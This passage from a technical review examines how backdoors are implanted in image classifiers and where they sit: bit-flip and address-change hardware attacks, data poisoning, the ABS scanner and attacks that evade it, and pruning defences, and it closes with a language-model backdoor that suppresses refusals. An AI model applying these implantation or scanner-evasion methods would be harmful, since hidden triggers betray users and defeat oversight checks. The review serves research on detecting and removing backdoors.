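Roy and colleagues designed ROBBIN to use the unwanted flips. It takes the chip's faults as fixed and searches for a way to pair pages of weights with pages of faults. For each page of weights, it tests the most promising fault patterns, applying every flip in each pattern. It keeps the pattern that most raises the attack success rate without pushing clean accuracy below a set floor, and stops once the success rate reaches a target.

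On an 8-bit ResNet-20, ROBBIN used 70 to 86 flips in 13 to 16 pages, depending on the chip. Tol and colleagues' attack used 100 to 115 flips in 45 to 50 pages. ROBBIN's success rate was about 90% on every chip, and clean accuracy averaged 85.4%, down from 90.73%.

Much of that success comes from the trigger, a 10 × 10 patch. In a test of a defence that prevents flips by keeping weights out of faulty pages, the trigger alone succeeded on 62% of images for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% for the full-precision one. With the second chip's faults, success rose to 95% and 90%, so the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points. They also lowered clean accuracy by five or six points.

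Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, construct their backdoors in the same way, but attack networks that run on a graphics processor sharing its memory with the main processor. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, each in two number formats:

| Network | Format | Pages in the network | Pages with flips | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
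| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 66 | 18 | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 3,657 | 130 | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 6,599 | 342 | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 265 | 52 | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 14,905 | 78 | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 23,678 | 250 | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

The average success rate was 88.9%, and the average clean accuracy was 86.3%, about six points lower than before the attack. Only the 8-bit VGG-16 meets the background section's example standard of more than 90% success and less than one point of clean accuracy lost.

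The flip counts include every fault in the affected pages, whether it helps the backdoor, harms it or does nothing. This makes them much looser upper bounds on the number of flips a backdoor needs than the counts from attacks that choose each bit. The counts are also only roughly related to network size. In 32-bit form, VGG-16 fills 56 times as many pages as ResNet-20, but its backdoor took only 1.4 times as many flips. The particular faults on the chip and the weights they hit probably matter as much as size.

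A hash check on the weights would detect a single flipped bit as reliably as 1,701. BridgeHammer tested such a check on the weights in memory just before the network starts running, and it took between 2 and 206 milliseconds on the 8-bit networks. The same check would not detect the attack on the accelerator, because that attack leaves the weights in memory unchanged.

### Five changed addresses, hundreds of changed weights

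A backdoor can also require few changes because each one affects many weights. In *Deep-TROJ*, Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues alter the addresses where the computer looks for the weights. Each address points to a block of 128 weights. A changed address points to a different block in the same network, so the computer uses that block twice and never uses the original. Changing five addresses can replace up to 640 weights.

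The attacker can't give these weights arbitrary values, because every replacement has to be a block that already exists. Ahmed and colleagues first find the five blocks with the largest gradients in the last few layers before the classification layer. They train these blocks and the trigger together, with a penalty that keeps each block close to some existing one. After each pass over the data, they replace each trained block with the most similar existing block.

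On ResNet-20, the attack succeeded 99.07% of the time and lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.41% to 92.27%. On nine ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Ahmed and colleagues assumed that an attacker could cause the necessary faults and did not carry out the attack on real memory.

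Ahmed and colleagues compare their five changes with ProFlip's 12 and TBT's 413, but they are counting changed addresses, while the other two numbers count bit flips. An address has 16 bits, and two addresses can differ in several of them, so changing five addresses may take many more than five flips. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many. Deep-TROJ also changes far more weights than ProFlip, which altered only two.

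Such a crude replacement may work so well because the trigger is large. It covers 14% of the image, the same as a 12 × 12 patch, and with a patch of that size Bai and colleagues needed an average of only 1.5 flips on ResNet-20. Ahmed and colleagues report a success rate of 8.98% before the attack, which is about chance. If they measured this with the finished trigger, it would suggest that the trigger achieves little alone, but they don't say whether they did. When they reduced the trigger to about 8% of the image, five address changes gave 91.29% success.

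## Backdoors learned from poisoned data: are they as concentrated?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker designed the trigger and chose which units to change. An attacker who poisons the training data chooses only the trigger and the target class, and training determines which weights and neurons carry the backdoor. The engineered attacks prove that a network can hold a backdoor in very few units, but not that training on poisoned data would concentrate it in so few.

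### Why training might concentrate a backdoor

Training on poisoned data minimises the same two losses as the engineered attacks, so a network with a single trigger-detecting neuron would be a good solution. Gradient descent may even lead towards such a network. If a neuron responds slightly to the trigger, training strengthens its connection to the target class, which increases the gradient that makes the neuron respond more. The trigger also looks the same in every poisoned image, so it is easier to learn than a dog or a truck.

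Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work this out exactly for a very small model:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f$ determines which of two classes the model predicts. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, and the second is one neuron that responds to the direction $u$ in the input. If $u$ points along the trigger, the neuron detects the trigger, and its response grows with the square of the trigger's strength. In their main analysis, Seddik and Seddik assume that $u$ has this direction. When they instead trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the overlap between $u$ and the trigger reached 60–95% of its maximum.

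The detector lets an attacker succeed with far fewer poisoned examples. An attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times stronger to keep the same success rate against a linear classifier, but only about three times stronger against the model with the neuron. This explains how one neuron can learn to detect a trigger. But the model has only one such neuron, so we can't use it to tell whether a network with thousands would use one or many.

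Large networks also have spare neurons, as Tyukin and colleagues found when they removed some. Hong and colleagues suggest that many inner neurons respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns that the rest of the network largely ignores. A backdoor could take over a few of these neurons without disrupting the network's normal task.

### Why training might spread it out

In OneFlip, the attacker picks a neuron and then computes a trigger to excite it. With poisoned data, the attacker chooses the trigger first, and there may be no neuron that responds strongly to it. TrojanNN tried an arbitrary logo and found that many neurons responded weakly and none strongly. Training can strengthen one of these responses, but it can also strengthen all of them a little.

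Ordinary training doesn't reward using few units, which is why Warnecke and colleagues had to add a penalty to get their smallest counts. Many training methods actually reward spreading, because they penalise the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ and weight $w$ adds $wa$ to the target logit. If $n$ neurons with the same activation share the work, each needs a weight of only $w/n$, and the penalty falls from $w^2$ to

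$$n\left(\frac{w}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{w^2}{n}$$

With ten neurons, the penalty is a tenth as large. This comparison leaves out how easily training can make ten neurons respond to the trigger, so neither argument settles the question.

### Artificial Brain Stimulation

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), several of whom had also worked on TrojanNN, present a scanner called Artificial Brain Stimulation (*ABS*). It is based on the assumption that a backdoor can be set off through a single neuron, and it needs the model and one clean image per class.

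For each neuron, ABS holds the rest of the layer at the values produced by a clean image, varies that neuron's activation over a wide range, and records how far each class's logit rises. It repeats this for the other images and keeps the smallest rise for each class, since a trigger should work on any image. A neuron ranks high if it raises one class's logit much more than any other's.

The ten highest-ranked neurons are only candidates, because a neuron that detects a real feature of a class can also raise that class's logit. For each candidate, ABS uses gradient descent to search for a small patch that excites the neuron and changes the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. It then tests the patch on images it didn't use in the search. ABS flags a model as suspicious if one candidate's patch succeeds far more often than patches for randomly chosen neurons.

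Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones. Of the backdoored models, 174 had learned their backdoors from poisoned data and three came from TrojanNN. The reconstructed patches worked on at least 90% of images for every combination of network and trigger except one, where they worked on 77%. In clean models, the best patch worked on 80%.

The ABS paper reports a detection rate above 90% in most cases. However, the detection rates in its comparison with Neural Cleanse are the patches' average success rates, not the share of models that ABS flagged. Backdoored models were still easy to tell from clean ones, because few clean models had a patch success rate near 80%.

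ABS found more than one suitable neuron in most models. In networks trained on poisoned data, an average of two to six of the ten candidates gave a patch about as good as the best one. The average was eight for the TrojanNN face models and seven for the age models, although TrojanNN builds its trigger to excite a chosen neuron. The true numbers could be higher, because ABS tried only ten candidates. The single-neuron assumption therefore means only that one neuron is enough to expose a backdoor, even if the backdoor uses several.

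### Attacks that evade the scanner

Liu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own scanner, ABS, by adding a third term to the training loss. One version penalised differences in activation between neurons in the same layer, so that no neuron would stand out. Two others penalised differences between a neuron's activations on clean and triggered images. The backdoors still worked on every triggered image. ABS detected all of these models, but it had to try 40 candidates instead of ten.

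A trigger with two parts is better at evading the ABS scanner. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a network that gives the target class only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, and this backdoor easily evades ABS. If one neuron detects the triangle and another the square, activating either one alone may not be enough to produce the target class. Activating one much more strongly might make up for the other, but ABS would also have to find a patch that does this.

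*FaceHack* (2020) uses changes to facial characteristics as triggers and finds that several neurons in the second-to-last layer respond strongly to them. It concludes that the ABS scanner would miss these backdoors. This doesn't follow, because ABS detected many models with several responsive neurons. ABS fails when no single neuron is enough to cause the misclassification, however many neurons respond.

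### Why one neuron can stand in for many

The logit formula explains how one neuron can set off a backdoor that normally uses dozens. Let $s_j$ be the amount by which the trigger raises feature neuron $j$. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, treat a backdoor as a shift of this kind, added to the features just before the classification layer. The shift improves the target class $t$'s position against a rival $c$ by

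$$\sum_j (w_{t,j}-w_{c,j})\,s_j$$

The target class wins if this exceeds the rival's lead.

Suppose the trigger raises the activations of 50 neurons by 0.5 each, and each neuron's weight to the target class is 0.4 higher than its weight to the strongest rival class. The target class gains 50 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 on the rival, which is enough to overcome a lead of 9. Without the trigger, raising just one of these neurons by 25 is also enough, because it produces the same gain of 25 × 0.4 = 10.

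That neuron is sufficient when a scanner drives it hard enough, but the backdoor doesn't need it, since the trigger still gives a gain of 9.8 after a defender deletes the neuron. The trigger works after any four deletions, and only the fifth brings the gain down to 9. Stimulating a neuron tests whether it is sufficient and deleting it tests whether it is necessary, but neither test measures how many neurons the trigger normally uses.

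The ABS patches don't isolate one neuron either. Liu and colleagues report that the patches look very similar to the original triggers, so the two probably excite many of the same neurons despite the penalty on changes elsewhere in the layer. Pang, Zhang and colleagues compared many attacks and defences in *TROJANZOO* and found that scanners such as ABS often recover a backdoor that partly overlaps with the attacker's.

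Strongly activating a neuron can also produce a chosen class in a network without a backdoor. ABS found patches that worked on up to 80% of images in clean CIFAR-10 models. Some of these patches looked like deer antlers and made the network classify images as deer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that all trained networks contain directions in their activations that an attacker can use as backdoors. A direction is a combination of activations that can involve many neurons.

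Iwahana and colleagues provide some evidence about the shift that real triggers cause. They computed the smallest shift that would move every clean image in a sample into the target class, measuring its size by the square root of the sum of its squares. For a single image and a single rival with lead $m$, the solution is

$$s = m\,\frac{w_t-w_c}{\lVert w_t-w_c\rVert^2}$$

This shift changes each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two weights. In the example, raising 50 neurons by 0.5 each gives a shift of size 3.5, while raising one neuron by 25 gives the same gain but requires a shift seven times as large. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the computed shift was strongly correlated with the shift the real trigger caused, so the real shift follows the weight differences to some extent. It would be concentrated in a few neurons only if those differences were, and Iwahana and colleagues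 don't report how many neurons are involved.

### Small changes to many weights

A backdoor can also consist of tiny changes throughout the network. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) started from clean CIFAR-10 networks and continued training on a mixture of clean and triggered images. After each step, they moved any weight that had strayed too far back to within a distance $\epsilon$ of its original value:

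$$|\hat\theta_i-\theta_i| \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every weight } i$$

This limits how much each weight can change but not how many weights change. The trigger, a black 5 × 5 square in the lower right corner, was fixed in advance, as in ordinary poisoning. The last column of the table compares the overall size of the changes with the overall size of the weights, each measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

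| Network | Limit per weight ($\epsilon$) | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 91.48% | 86.82% | 18.11% | 1.76% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 91.48% | 87.27% | 90.62% | 4.20% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 91.48% | 89.76% | 99.78% | 6.88% |
| ResNet-20 | none | 91.48% | 90.21% | 99.98% | 9.14% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 93.27% | 89.34% | 75.39% | 2.90% |
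| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 93.27% | 91.95% | 99.92% | 5.65% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.01 | 93.27% | 92.23% | 99.99% | 9.49% |
| ResNet-56 | none | 93.27% | 92.89% | 99.99% | 13.02% |

With each weight's change limited to 0.005, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on both networks, and 99.42% of the time on ResNet-32. The largest weight in ResNet-20 is about 2.2, so no weight changed by more than about a quarter of a percent of that value. Clean accuracy fell more under tighter limits, probably because smaller changes made it harder to satisfy both losses. At a limit of 0.002, the attack worked much better on the deeper network, which fits the idea that the backdoor can be spread over more weights.

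The rows without a limit are the most relevant to ordinary poisoning. Training could have made a few large changes, but the largest change in ResNet-20 was only about 0.05. The published figures also show that the changes were widespread, and more evenly distributed than the weights themselves. The square root of the sum of squares was 9.14% as large for the changes as for the weights, while the sum of absolute values was 10.85% as large. For a given sum of squares, the sum of absolute values is larger when the total is divided more evenly.

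This evidence is limited because Garg and colleagues started from a trained network, and training that starts near a good solution tends to stay near it. They also didn't try undoing the smallest changes, some of which may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

Widespread weight changes can still produce a concentrated response. A filter in the last part of ResNet-20 has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. If all its inputs are 1 and every weight rises by 0.005, their weighted sum rises by 2.88. Small changes in one filter can therefore turn a channel that barely responds into a strong trigger detector, and we can't tell whether this has happened by counting changed weights.

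Small weight changes can also have a large combined effect when a model is compressed. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) tests models whose backdoors stay inactive until compression. Setting the smallest 10% of weights to zero reliably activated the backdoor in most of the architectures, although MobileNetV2 needed 50%. An attacker designed these models to behave this way, so they show that such backdoors are possible but not that poisoning usually produces them.

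### Removing the channels that respond to the trigger

An investigator who knows the trigger can test whether a learned backdoor depends on a few channels by measuring how strongly each channel responds to the trigger and removing those that respond most. Xu and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 512 channels in the last group of convolutional layers, they measured the average size of the difference between its outputs on the same images with and without the trigger.

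In the backdoored networks, some channels responded far more than the rest. Xu and colleagues zeroed the weights of every channel whose response exceeded a threshold. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold that made the backdoor fail while clean accuracy stayed high. This is the best direct evidence that learned backdoors are concentrated, because it shows that these backdoors needed a group of channels that the main task could largely do without. Xu and colleagues don't say how many channels were in that group, so it's unclear how concentrated the backdoors were.

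They also tested four pruning defences that don't require knowing the trigger: fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP. ANP targets channels that are sensitive to harmful noise in their weights, and CLP targets channels that could greatly amplify a small change in the input. RNP makes the network unlearn and relearn its task to expose suspicious channels. The table gives attack success rates. For attacks that use poisoning, 5% of the training data was poisoned.

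| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 13.82% |
| Blend (faint pattern over the image) | 100% | 99.99% | 0.33% | 0.54% | 57.98% |
| AdvDoor (optimised faint pattern) | 100% | 98.69% | 28.83% | 6.13% | 44.60% |
| Narcissus (correctly labelled poison) | 99.64% | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 94.59% |
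| Cao and colleagues' single-neuron path | 100% | 0.03% | 9.55% | 9.57% | 0.90% |
| Grond | 98.04% | 99.73% | 94.01% | 87.89% | 85.22% |

ANP almost eliminated the BadNets and Blend backdoors and reduced clean accuracy by less than two points. These backdoors are therefore fairly concentrated, but they differ from the engineered path with one neuron per layer, which all four defences broke. Fine-pruning hardly affected Blend, so training evidently didn't put that backdoor in channels that are idle on clean images. This counts against the simplest version of the argument from spare neurons.

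The Grond attack shows that a learned backdoor doesn't have to be concentrated. To spread the backdoor, it resets certain channels after each pass over the training data: those whose estimated ability to amplify input changes is more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. When Xu and colleagues used the known trigger to identify and remove the most responsive channels, clean accuracy fell too, so the backdoor and the main task shared channels.

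After CLP, Grond's attack success rate was 87.89%, while AdvDoor's fell to 6.13%, even though both use the same trigger and target class. That trigger is an optimised pattern that might fool a network even without a backdoor, and pruning couldn't remove that effect. Since both attacks share the trigger, most of the difference must come from how the two networks learned the backdoor.

However, a backdoor can resist a scanner without being spread out. DFST, another attack in the comparison, uses a training procedure that discourages the network from learning simple trigger features, but its success rate still fell from 100% to 3.72% after ANP.

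How the attacker poisons the data also seems to matter. Narcissus adds its trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct. Three of the four defences barely weakened it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for correctly labelled poison in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Removing the least active neurons until clean accuracy fell by four points never lowered the attack's success rate by more than 28 points, and in three cases didn't lower it at all. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger in neurons it also uses for clean inputs.

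That explanation is plausible, but the test chose which neurons to remove by how inactive they were, not by how strongly they responded to the trigger. The backdoor would have survived equally well in one active neuron or in hundreds. Pruning results also differ between backdoors in language models. In *ToxScreen* (2026), removing parts of the model disabled a backdoor that suppresses refusals before general ability fell much, while a backdoor that changes sentiment persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated.
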